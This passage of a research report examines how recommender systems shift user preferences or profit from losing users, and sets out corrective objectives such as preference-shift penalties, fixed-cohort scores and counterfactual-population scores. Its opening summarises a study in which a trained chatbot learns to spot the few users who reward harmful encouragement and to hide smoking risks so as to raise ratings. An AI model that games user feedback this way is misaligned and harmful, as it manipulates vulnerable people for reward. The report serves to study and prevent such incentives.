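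One of Williams and colleagues' settings closely matches the causal diagram. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, a user who goes ahead has a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Its advice thus changed users in a way that raised their ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

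In another setting, users described problems such as substance abuse to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. This resembles the first phase of the political recommender's strategy, in which it identifies what kind of user it has. But the chatbot mainly exploits a weakness the user already has, and it needs no long-term plan because these users reward the harmful answer immediately.

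Williams and colleagues trained their models on conversations of only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users. The simulated users rate conversations but never decide whether to come back, so the experiment doesn't show whether exploited users would be more or less likely to stay.

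## Estimating preference shifts before deployment

If a recommender can change what people want, its owner has reason to find out how before launching it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell train a model of users' changing preferences on old logs and use it to simulate how those users would respond to a new recommender. They penalise recommenders that push preferences away from a baseline. In their simulation, the penalty keeps preferences much closer to the baseline but lowers engagement somewhat. However, their simulated users can't leave, and in real logs a change in which users are present can look like a change in what people want.

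### From past choices to simulated futures

At each step, a user sees a slate, which is a set of recommended items, and picks one. The logs record the slate and the choice but not the preference behind it, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues assume a rule that connects them:

chance of choosing an item is proportional to (its share of the slate) × exp(β × its value to the user)

Here β sets how consistently the user picks what they value most. Suppose β is 1 and a user values thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0. This user picks a thriller 73% of the time when half the slate is thrillers, but only 40% of the time when a fifth of it is (own calculation). If a model ignored the slate, its estimate of the user's interest in thrillers would fall even though that interest had not changed.

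The estimate then takes four steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.
2. The choice rule turns that distribution and the next slate into a predicted chance for each item. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices users made. The network never sees a preference directly.
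3. To try out a new recommender, the researchers give the network a user's real history, let the new recommender produce the next slate, and draw a choice at random from the predicted chances.
4. They add this slate and choice to the history as if they had happened, then repeat. The average over many simulated futures is the expected path of the user's preferences.

Earlier simulations, such as those by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, specified by hand how recommendations change people. This method learns those changes from data, but it still needs the choice rule. Even with the rule, different preferences can explain the same choices, and without one this ambiguity would be much worse. A company can partly check the rule, because a wrong one tends to predict choices less well. In a test with a somewhat wrong rule, the estimates were still about as good as those of a benchmark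 that was given exactly how preferences changed.

Earlier recommenders may have already changed current users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices. They can then simulate how those preferences would have developed if the user had started with a different recommender.

Histories are also ambiguous, because someone who keeps choosing thrillers may have acquired the taste from earlier thrillers or may always have had it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses Netflix data, calls separating these explanations the central empirical problem in research on how past choices affect later ones, and traces the problem to 1981 work by the economist James Heckman.

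### Two baselines for a safe shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues decide which shifts to penalise by defining "safe shifts", the preference changes they are willing to trust. Their first baseline is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. Their second is the preferences the user would have developed under a random recommender, and they call these changes natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who knew about all the content and could choose freely from it. Random slates are a practical substitute because the recommender then doesn't influence what the user sees.

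The distance from a baseline depends on how the user would value the items they chose:

distance = value under the user's current preferences − value under the baseline preferences

Suppose someone joined a service for documentaries and now mostly watches celebrity gossip. They may value the gossip highly under their current preferences but very little under their initial ones, so the distance is large.

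The penalised recommender maximises the expected total over time of

V(current) + ν₁ × V(initial) + ν₂ × V(random)

where each V is the value of the chosen item under the preferences named in brackets. In the experiments both weights, ν₁ and ν₂, are 1. This is equivalent to maximising engagement minus one third of each distance (own derivation).

Neither baseline defines what is good for the user. A recommender that kept everyone's tastes fixed would score well against the first baseline, even if it stopped people from discovering jazz. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they combine several imperfect standards so that the result doesn't depend on any single one.

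### Ten thousand simulated histories

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. They generated 10,000 trajectories, each with ten choices, under a mixture of recommenders. They trained on 7,500 and checked the predictions on the other 2,500.

The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle, and most users start near 130 degrees. The researchers adapt an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues (2021) and assume that people drift towards preferences that would let them enjoy what they expect to see. Simulated users also overestimate the share of the most common type of item. After a slate with 60% of one type and 40% of another, a user expects future slates to contain 77% of the first type (own calculation).

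The researchers gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences by making users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. This consistency, β, peaks at 1 near 80 degrees and at 4 near 270 degrees. With a β of 4, the thriller fan would pick a thriller from an evenly split slate 98% of the time instead of 73% (own calculation). A recommender can therefore increase engagement by moving users toward the parts of the circle where they are easier to satisfy.

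The table gives average totals over 1,000 trajectories when the researchers train and score the recommenders using the simulation's true rules. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which here plans ahead.

| Value of chosen items | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
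| By preferences under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL recommender got the most engagement by gathering users into one region of the circle. What they chose there had an average value of zero under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender did no planning but still moved users in the same direction, though less far.

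The penalty cut the RL recommender's engagement by 30% and raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. Some of that rise is expected because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so the drop in engagement is more informative. The penalised recommender's engagement was only about 8% lower than that of the myopic recommender, which is a more common type in practice.

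On average, its users also valued their choices more by their initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), so the recommender suited their earlier tastes better. This may be acceptable if the change in preferences was unwelcome, but it would be a poor way to treat someone whose tastes had matured.

### When the user model is learned

A real company would not know the true rules by which preferences change, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues repeated the exercise with recommenders trained entirely on users simulated by the learned model. They scored these recommenders twice, once with the learned model's estimates and once with the true rules.

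| RL recommender | Engagement (true) | Combined score (estimated) | Combined score (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 6.40 | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | 5.48 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The penalty still works, and the learned model ranks the two recommenders correctly. Its estimate is close to the true score for the penalised recommender but more than twice the true score for the unpenalised one. Measured against the random-slate baseline, it scored the unpenalised recommender at +1.48, but the true figure was −1.83. This is probably because the unpenalised recommender takes users into situations that are rare in the training data. A company could use such a model to choose between recommenders, but the model might badly underestimate how much the worse one would shift people's preferences.

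### Users whose histories stop

Every simulated user makes all ten choices and must pick something from each slate. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing. That option would let users skip a slate, but it would not represent users who leave and stop producing data.

In an example invented for this report, a music service has 100 listeners and offers each one equal numbers of mainstream and niche tracks. The 60 mainstream listeners choose a niche track 20% of the time, and the 40 niche listeners choose one 70% of the time. Nobody's taste changes. After a new recommender launches, a tenth of the mainstream listeners and half of the niche listeners leave, so 54 mainstream and 20 niche listeners remain.

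| Who is counted | Niche choices before | Niche choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone present | 40% | 33.5% |
| The 74 who stayed | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| All 100, if leavers keep their tastes | 40% | 40% |

An analyst who compared the users present before with those present after would see taste move 6.5 points towards the mainstream, but the whole change is a selection effect.

A model that follows individuals can make a smaller version of the same mistake. Suppose each listener makes one choice, some leave, and the rest make a second choice, so the model can learn about second choices only from those who stayed. Of all listeners who first chose a niche track, 55% would choose niche again, but only 48% of those who stayed do, because committed niche listeners were more likely to leave. After a mainstream first choice, the figures are 30% and 26%. When the model simulates all 100 listeners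 with no departures, average niche choices fall from 40% to 35% (own calculations), so an effect of people leaving appears as a change in taste.

Panel data, which follow the same people over time, help to correct this. If the service has a long enough record of each listener's choices from before the launch, it can compare the 74 stayers with their earlier selves and find no change. It can also model departures by estimating each person's chance of leaving at every step. If half of the niche listeners have left, each remaining one counts double and each remaining mainstream listener counts as 1.11, which brings the weighted average back to 40%.

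This weighting assumes that the niche listeners who stay resemble those who go. Suppose the 20 who stay do change and now choose niche tracks 50% of the time, a fall of 20 points that the panel correctly shows. The average effect on the original 40 is 10 points if the tastes of the 20 who left wouldn't have moved, and 20 points if they were just as changeable (own calculation). The logs contain nothing about the leavers' later tastes, so the service would have to contact them to distinguish these cases. Preference baselines also don't address who should be present, although a later section applies the idea of a reference policy to that question.

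### A random feed for two million people

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the random-recommender baseline on real people. From February to December 2023, an Indian social media platform with about 200 million monthly users, which Kalra calls TipTop, replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users with randomised ones. Another 6 million kept the normal feed. The main analysis covers the first month for 231,814 users of the Hindi version who had been active before the experiment.

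The randomised feed was milder than a uniform draw from all posts, because the platform replaced each treated user's learned preferences with random ones close to the average user's. Even so, time on the platform fell by 35%, from about seven hours a month to four and a half. In Sparr's simulation, everyone who received random recommendations eventually left. A company that measured "natural" preferences on a random feed might therefore be measuring the tastes of unusually patient users.

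How much people's use fell also depended on their tastes. Kalra classified posts as toxic if a Google language model gave them a high enough score for abusiveness, and concentrated on hostility towards India's Muslim minority. The fifth of users who had previously seen the highest proportion of toxic posts viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds on the random feed, while the fifth who had seen the lowest proportion didn't cut back at all. A platform that averaged everything people viewed or shared would give the first group less weight than before, even if nobody's opinions had changed.

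Treated users were also somewhat more likely to leave. To see how much this could affect the results, Kalra used Lee bounds. If one version of a service keeps more of its users, the analyst removes the surplus from that group, first by dropping the users with the highest outcomes and then by dropping those with the lowest instead. The effect on people who would have stayed either way lies between the two results, provided that the change doesn't make some people leave and others stay. Few users left because of the random feed, so the bounds were narrow.

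Treated users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Kalra uses a model in which people have fixed tastes but also take cues from their feed about what is acceptable, and estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of them by 0.16%. If each further 1% cut had the same proportional effect, halving exposure would reduce sharing by about 10% (own calculation).

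That estimate depends on the model, so a survey of over 8,000 randomly selected participants is useful additional evidence. Interviewers could phone people even if they had stopped using the app, whereas logs only cover people who still use it. Political attitudes in the two groups were indistinguishable, and the data rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. About 40% of those contacted by phone responded, so the survey may still have missed people whose attitudes changed. The results suggest that nearly a year without personalisation had little effect on users' political views, even though one month was enough to change how much they used the service.

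### Effects that fade and effects that last

If a recommender has changed people's tastes, the change should outlast the recommendations that caused it. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues followed 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, about half saw ten podcast recommendations based on their music listening. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

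Personalisation raised the number of people who streamed a podcast by 36% and the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29%. About a quarter of the podcast listeners in the personalised group wouldn't otherwise have listened (own calculation, assuming that personalisation stopped nobody from listening). This makes it hard to compare listeners across the two groups.

The measured effect on variety depends on which users are counted. Across all users, the variety of podcast categories was 21% higher in the personalised group, because people who streamed nothing had a variety of zero and that group had fewer of them. Among listeners, variety was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. To account for the change in who listened, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either set of recommendations and found a fall of 11.3%. The change in who listened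 therefore explains almost none of the fall, although the estimate depends on statistical assumptions because nobody can observe whether a listener would also have listened under the other recommendations.

During the experiment, people in the personalised group also streamed 10% more podcasts from parts of the app that the recommendations didn't cover. But after the experiment ended, the effects on both listening and variety shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This is evidence against a lasting change in taste, at least after two weeks, but it isn't conclusive. Spotify varied how prominently it displayed podcasts in the following months, so people with a new taste for them may have had fewer reminders to listen.

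A lasting effect may reflect what the recommender has learned rather than a change in users' tastes. After the sleep-reminder campaign on a Chinese video platform, viewing stayed higher for weeks, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the recommender's learning. In their model, users' underlying preferences never change. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same recommendations after the test, as Google's researchers did with advertisements. On a personalised service, that means temporarily ignoring what the recommender learned during the test.

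Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model the opposite possibility, that people come to like what they repeatedly see. In their model, the recommender always somewhat underestimates how strongly users like or dislike an item. If it predicts a 62% chance that a moderately susceptible user will like an item, the true chance might be 79% (own calculation from their formula). The recommender raises its estimate, but the user's preference moves further ahead. They prove that the estimated preferences keep growing stronger and never settle, which follows from the assumption that exposure always reinforces taste.

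They also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. It covered users who were shown borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, in more than a quarter of their videos over a week. For 37,000 of them, Facebook multiplied the ranking scores of videos with borderline nudity by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. The treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

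If repeated exposure had made these users want more borderline videos, cutting the supply should have reduced their engagement, at least at first. Engagement rose instead, which fits better with a recommender that had been showing them more of these videos than they wanted. However, Kalimeris and colleagues did not measure the users' tastes or how many of them left, and three weeks may be too short for a taste to fade.

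## Fixed-cohort objectives

Penalising preference shifts doesn't stop a recommender from gaining by losing users, because someone who has left makes no more choices to penalise. A fixed-cohort objective deals with departures by settling in advance who counts. The platform lists everyone present on a start date, scores each of them under the new recommender whether or not they are still there, and divides by the original number:

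score = (sum of outcomes for those who stay + b × number who leave) ÷ number present at the start

Here b is the value the platform assigns to each person who leaves, in the same units as the outcome.

In the 100-user example, setting b to zero gives the earlier figure for hours per original user, which fell from 6.8 to 5.6. If leaving is worth the equivalent of 4 hours a week to each of the 30 leavers, that adds 120 hours to the 560 from those who stay, and the score remains 6.8 (own calculation).

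When a user leaves, the score changes by (b − y)/N, where b is the value assigned to a user who leaves, y is the outcome that user would have had by staying, and N is the original number of users. If b is zero, a departure raises the score only if that user's outcome would have been negative.

### What leaving is worth

Zero is the correct score for someone who has left if the score only measures hours of use, but it is a judgement if the score is meant to show how well the recommender serves people. A former user may have found a better service, gone back to the radio, or lost something they relied on. The value of b depends on how good their alternative is, which can't be measured from usage logs. A survey of former users would help, but someone would still have to convert the answers into hours.

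Medical researchers face a harder version of this problem when patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, prefers not to give death a quality-of-life score, because people could differ in how they weigh death against a poor quality of life. A weak 90-year-old might prefer the poor quality of life, while an Olympic athlete might not. Rubin writes that a conclusion that depends on scoring death as zero "conflates facts with value judgments".

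Using one b for everybody also hides differences between users. Suppose 20 of the 30 leavers find a service worth 6 hours a week to them and the other ten find nothing. The average is still 4, so the score remains neutral. But the ten have each lost the equivalent of 2 hours a week, and the 60 easy-to-please users have each lost 1 hour (own calculation).

A company can avoid choosing b by reporting the value at which its decision would change. In the 100-user example, this is 4 hours, the 120 lost hours divided by the 30 leavers. Among Pandora's existing listeners, an extra ad per hour eventually cut total hours by about twice the percentage that it cut active listeners. The heavier ad load therefore lowers the score unless leaving was worth about twice the average remaining listener's hours (own calculation). The conclusion about Pandora's ads holds for a wide range of b, unlike the one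 in the 100-user example.

### Counting people as assigned

Randomised medical trials have a similar rule, called intention-to-treat analysis. Researchers analyse every participant as part of the group they were assigned to, including those who stop taking the treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) explains that random assignment balances the groups at the start, and that leaving people out because of what happened later can upset that balance.

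Some outcomes no longer exist after an event such as a patient's death. In these cases, the guidance allows researchers to build the event into the outcome, for instance by giving patients who die a value that reflects their inability to function. This value serves the same purpose as b. The guidance also says it would be inappropriate to summarise the effect of a life-saving treatment only by an average among survivors.

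*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) applies intention-to-treat to online tests, where a platform may assign users to a version before the test starts and some never appear. According to the paper, absence is far from random, since infrequent users are more likely to be missing. Its method records a zero for each absent user, but the metric still divides by the number who appeared. Recording zeros for users who leave produces a fixed-cohort score only if the denominator also counts them.

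A hypothetical example from Rubin shows how comparing survivors can mislead. A fifth of patients survive with or without a drug, and the drug raises their quality of life from 700 to 900. Another 40% survive only with the drug, at 600, and 20% survive only without it, at 800. The rest die either way. Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears to reduce quality of life by 50 points. But it raises quality of life by 200 points for patients who survive either way, the only group with a score in both cases.

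The two averages describe different people. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) point out in *Identification multiplicity across study designs* that a comparison of such averages need not be a causal effect in any fixed population.

### People who would stay either way

The 200 points in Rubin's example are the survivor average causal effect, the average effect on people who would survive under either treatment. For two recommenders, it is

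average of (use under the new one − use under the old one), among people who would stay with either

This applies principal stratification, which sorts people by what they would do under each version. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (2025) labels the four types always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors. On a platform, these are users who would stay with both recommenders, only the new one, only the old one, or neither. Each user gets only one recommender, so the platform generally can't tell which type a user is.

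Suppose the 100-user example is a randomised test with 100 users in each version, and nobody leaves the old one. The 70 users who stay with the new version would have stayed with either version. Sixty of them lose an hour and ten are unaffected, so the survivor effect is −0.86 hours, the same as the within-user effect. Comparing the active users in each version gives +1.2 hours (own calculation).

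The company could calculate −0.86 here only because the example specifies everyone's behaviour. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists six assumptions for estimating the effect from real data. Randomisation tends to satisfy the assumptions about how people were assigned, but two of the others are strong.

One is monotonicity, which here means that one version never drives away anyone the other would have kept. *Interpreting Hierarchical Composite Endpoints with Survival and Longitudinal Outcomes* (2026) stresses that randomisation doesn't guarantee this. According to *Bayesian inference for cluster-randomized trials with multivariate outcomes* (2025), it may fail when a trial compares two active treatments and nobody knows which is better. Two rival recommenders are often in that position. A version that favours hits might keep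 some mainstream listeners the other would lose, but drive away some niche listeners the other would keep.

The other strong assumption is that, among old-version users with the same recorded characteristics, those who would have left the new version use the service as much, on average, as those who would have stayed. The assumption applies to the old version because it keeps more people. In the example, it holds if the company knows who is easy to please, because everyone of a given type uses the old version equally. Without that information, the company has to treat the 30 leavers as average users, and its estimate is +1.2, which has the wrong sign (own calculation).

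Without that assumption, the company can still calculate Lee bounds, as Kalra did for the random feed. Here the bounds on the survivor effect are −0.86 and +2.57 hours (own calculation), so they don't show whether the new recommender helped.

Even a correct estimate may describe an unrepresentative group. Barnatchez and colleagues note that the people who would survive either way can differ from those who enrolled, and that this group changes during a study. They recommend reporting how much its characteristics differ from those of the original participants. In the 100-user example, easy-to-please users make up 60% of the original group and 86% of those who would stay either way.

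The survivor effect can help explain why a score changed, but it would be a poor objective. Suppose a recommender adds an hour of engagement for each of the 60 easy users and removes an hour for each of the 40 hard-to-please users. If everyone stays, the survivor effect is +0.2 hours per user. If all 40 hard-to-please users leave, it rises to +1 hour, because the users the recommender harmed are no longer in the average (own calculation).

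### An objective that counts non-participants

Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, train a system on an objective that includes people who aren't using the system. They start with a fixed population divided into groups. A group's participation is the share of its members who are active, so someone who leaves counts as zero. They aim for participation in every group to approach 100% over time, which they call asymptotically fair participation.

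In their model, an active user who gets a correct prediction stays, and one who gets a wrong prediction usually leaves. Inactive people have a small chance of joining or returning. In the experiments, a larger number of active members also attracts more newcomers. To plan ahead, Chen and colleagues approximate all this with one equation per group:

next participation = joining rate × share inactive + staying rate × share active

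Both rates rise as the system's predictions for the group improve. The planning method comes from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal over time:

1. Start with a sequence of models, one for each time step, and simulate how participation changes.
2. Work backwards from the end to find how much a small change in each group's participation at each step would alter the final score.
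3. Adjust each model to improve the final score, then repeat.

The planned models may make more errors for the larger group early on if this keeps members of the smaller group from leaving. Ordinary retraining on current users doesn't account for that trade-off.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on two real datasets, one of incomes and one of criminal defendants (COMPAS). Neither real dataset records people leaving a service, so the researchers simulated departures. One group started at 40% participation and the other at 60%. The table shows the first group's final participation in simulations where one wrong prediction is usually enough to make a user leave.

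| Training method | Artificial data | Income data | COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error among current users | 32.3% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| Lowest error for the worst-served group of current users | 22.4% | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (trust region policy optimisation) | 64.5% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| Optimal control | 92.0% | 31.8% | 27.4% |

On the artificial data, optimal control kept almost everyone. The larger group finished at about 97%, compared with 100% under ordinary training (own calculation from the published scores). But on the real datasets the smaller group shrank under every method, and planning ahead reduced the loss by at most a few points. Full participation may be impossible when no available model predicts well for everyone. The method also needs a good approximation of how people respond to errors, which is easier to get in simulations than on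 a real platform.

Training for the worst-served group did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues argue that methods of this kind account for only one step ahead. A selection effect may also contribute. Suppose 400 of a group's 1,000 members are active and the model is right about 300 of them. If most of the other 100 leave, the model's error for the group falls from 25% to nearly zero. A method that targets high error among current users then has little to correct, although nearly 700 of the group's members are not active (own example).

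Written as a fixed-cohort score, this objective gives each participant a value of one and sets b to zero. Unlike the 100-user version, it includes people who weren't active at the start. But it is highest when everyone participates, even if some people would be better off elsewhere.

### What the score still rewards

A fixed-cohort score removes the gain from losing users when b is zero, but a recommender can still raise the score by changing the users it has. If it gives the 60 easy users a habit that takes them from 10 hours to 12 and nobody leaves, the score rises from 6.8 to 8.0 (own calculation), the same figure that the average per active user reached when 30 people left. The score rises equally whether the extra hours reflect better recommendations or a preference shift. A platform could instead score each person's choices by their initial preferences, but it would need to estimate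 those preferences with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' method and accept its assumptions.

Setting b to zero also rewards a platform for keeping people who would be better off leaving. In the example, 20 users could get the equivalent of 6 hours a week from another service. If the platform makes cancelling so awkward that they stay and use the platform for 2 hours a week, its score rises by 0.4, but those users together lose the equivalent of 80 hours a week (own calculation). On a job site like Wantedly Visit, someone who leaves because they have found work would count as a failure.

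Raising b reduces this problem but can bring back the original one. With b at 4, each user who gets 2 hours from the service raises the score by leaving. If the ten remaining hard-to-please users also left, the score would rise from 6.8 to 7.0 (own calculation). That is a real improvement if they have something better to do, but if b is too high for them, the platform raises its score by driving away people who needed the service.

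### Floors, totals and newcomers

The same departures affect other measures differently. The last column of this table adds the ten newcomers from the earlier example, who each use the service for 12 hours a week (own calculation).

| Measure | Before | After 30 leave | After 10 also join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per active user | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Total hours | 680 | 560 | 680 |
| Fixed cohort, b = 0 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
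| Fixed cohort, b = 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Hard-to-please users, those present only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard-to-please users, fixed cohort with b = 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A floor requires the worst-off group's score to stay above some level. A floor of 1.5 hours would block the change if it applied to all 40 original hard-to-please users, but not if it applied only to those who remain. Worst-case training, which protects groups the platform hasn't identified, also uses current users' errors, so it can miss people who have already left.

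A floor can protect users whom a platform might neglect even when it maximises a fixed-cohort average. Keinan and Ben-Porat's platform already counts every arriving user, yet its best policy gives up on half of them. Maximising the worse-off type's score would serve both types reasonably well, but the overall average would fall by more than half. The platform therefore has to decide how much of other users' benefit to give up for the worst-off group.

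In the example, total hours recover because they include newcomers' hours, which hides the loss to the original users. The fixed-cohort score with b at zero still shows that loss, but it does not depend on how well the platform serves the newcomers.

Fixed cohorts also lose members over time. By the end of Pandora's experiment, a score for a cohort like its control group would have depended on the assumed b for more than half the members. Departures that happen under both versions cancel out when the two are compared, but the remaining users may have little in common with new users.

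Rolling cohorts offer a compromise. For example, the platform could start a new list of users every month and follow each list for a year, so newcomers soon count and no list gets very old. However, people who have already left don't appear on later lists. If the platform in the example starts a second cohort after the 30 departures, and nothing else changes, the first cohort scores 5.6 with b at zero and the second scores 8.0 (own calculation). Treating the higher score as an improvement would again ignore the people who left. Comparing two recommenders within each cohort avoids this mistake only if neither recommender drove people away before the cohort started. Cohorts also leave out people who would have joined only under a different recommender.

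## Counterfactual-population objectives

A counterfactual-population objective includes the newcomers that a fixed cohort leaves out. It scores a recommender on the users who would have been present under a reference policy, which may be another recommender or none at all. If users fall into types, then

score = sum over types of (type's share of the reference population × type's average outcome under the new recommender)

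Unlike a fixed cohort, the reference population gains people who would have joined under the reference policy and loses those who would have left under it. In Pandora's experiment, a score based on this population would have excluded the control-group listeners who left and included the newcomers Pandora had assigned to that group. In any long randomised test that also assigns newcomers, the control group shows roughly who would be present under the current system.

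### Reweighting the users who remain

In the 100-user example, the new recommender ends up with 60 easy-to-please users at 9 hours a week and ten hard-to-please users at 2 hours, an average of 8.0. Under the old recommender the mix would have stayed at 60 to 40. Restoring that mix gives

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2

which is below the old recommender's 6.8 (own calculation). Each remaining hard-to-please user counts four times, just as each remaining niche listener counted double in the earlier example of weighting. Statisticians call the method inverse propensity weighting.

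*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) uses such weights to train and evaluate recommenders on data biased by what users choose to rate and what the system shows them. In an example from *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020), most ratings of horror films come from horror fans. The 100-user example applies the same idea to missing users rather than missing ratings.

Whether newcomers count depends on why they joined. Suppose ten people join and use the service for 12 hours a week, which raises the observed average to 8.5. If they joined only because of the new recommender, they aren't in the reference population, and the new recommender's score stays at 6.2. If they would have joined anyway and used the old version just as much, they are in the reference population, and the new recommender scores 6.7 and the old one 7.3 (own calculation).

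The reweighted score of 6.2 is higher than the fixed-cohort score of 5.6 because it counts each of the 30 leavers at 2 hours a week, the amount that similar users still get. A departure therefore doesn't change the score, as long as leavers resemble the hard-to-please users who stayed. If the leavers would have used the new version for only half an hour a week, the correct figure is 5.75 (own calculation). A platform could instead assign zero to anyone who has left the reference population. That would still reward retention, but the platform would again have to decide how to value a departure.

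Reweighting also becomes less precise as a type shrinks. The 70 remaining users provide about as much information as 45 equally weighted ones. If only one hard-to-please user remained, that person would represent 40, and the 61 remaining users would provide only about as much information as six (own calculations). If none remained, the platform would need other data, such as the first visits of hard-to-please newcomers.

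A recommender can still raise the reweighted score by driving away the less engaged users within a type. Suppose half of the hard-to-please users spend 3 hours a week on the service and half spend 1. Driving away those who spend 1 hour, with no other change, raises the type's average from 2 hours to 3 and the reweighted score from 6.8 to 7.2 (own calculation). Using finer types reduces this problem but leaves fewer people in each type.

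### Scoring an action as if part of the world hadn't changed

Reweighting corrects a score after a test. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a method, developed for a broader problem, that can be used to train a system on a counterfactual score from the start. The method starts from a causal influence diagram, like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans drew for user tampering, that marks which variables are the system's decisions and which are its rewards.

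*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. For a platform that maximises an average over active users, one such chain is

recommendation → who is present → average engagement

The decision must be able to affect the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though the program had no way to cause this.

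Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a company to rank them. The method leaves the reward for everything else as it is and breaks the chain through the delicate part:

1. Choose a trustworthy default policy and simulate how the delicate part would develop under it.
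2. Simulate how the action under consideration would affect everything else.
3. Calculate the reward from the results of step 2, with the delicate part set to its value from step 1.

An action can't raise its score by changing the delicate part, because the score excludes the effects of that change. If simulating a default policy is too hard, designers can instead calculate the score using a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or hold it at a known value in the calculation.

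A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) gives an example. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but doing so makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post. The expected number of clicks is 2.0 if the site shows only pandas and 0.97 if it shows only cats. If the system scores later posts as if the user's opinion of pandas hadn't changed, pandas score 0.66, so it shows cats (own calculations).

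Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment shows how such a system responds when the delicate part changes for other reasons. A simulated agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for the short path, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, while an agent trained with the person's position as the delicate part takes the long path. When the researchers made the second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear.

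### Treating presence as delicate

The second experiment uses Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where copying the most accurate networks had made the audience and its interests shift more. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate. To choose which networks to copy, they scored each one as if those interests had stayed at their starting values, developed under random recommendations, or followed a simple rule.

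All three versions slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the random-recommender version did slightly better than the others. Training took less than 15% longer. Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping, the remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues, as a restricted form of the same method.

They did not protect the mix of readers, because they considered it acceptable for a recommender to build loyalty through good service. They left loyalty and visits out of the delicate part, and the user base changed about as fast as before. Treating users' presence as delicate is this report's extension of their method, and the experiment doesn't test it.

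With this extension, the site would score each network on visitors drawn from the reference population. Suppose there are ten types of reader, and a network predicts clicks correctly on 60% of visits by one type and 20% of visits by the other nine. If the predictable type grows from a tenth of all visits to a third, accuracy on actual visits rises from 24% to 33%. Accuracy on the reference mix stays at 24% (own calculation), so a network gains no advantage from attracting predictable readers or losing unpredictable ones when the site chooses which networks to copy.

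The extension must also specify when the reference population starts. In the ice cream experiment, the agent takes the person's current position as given each time it acts, which is why it can use the short path after an accident. If a platform likewise restarted its reference from the current users at every decision, it would stop counting users it had already lost. To keep counting them, it would have to simulate the reference population from a fixed earlier date.

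### Which reference?

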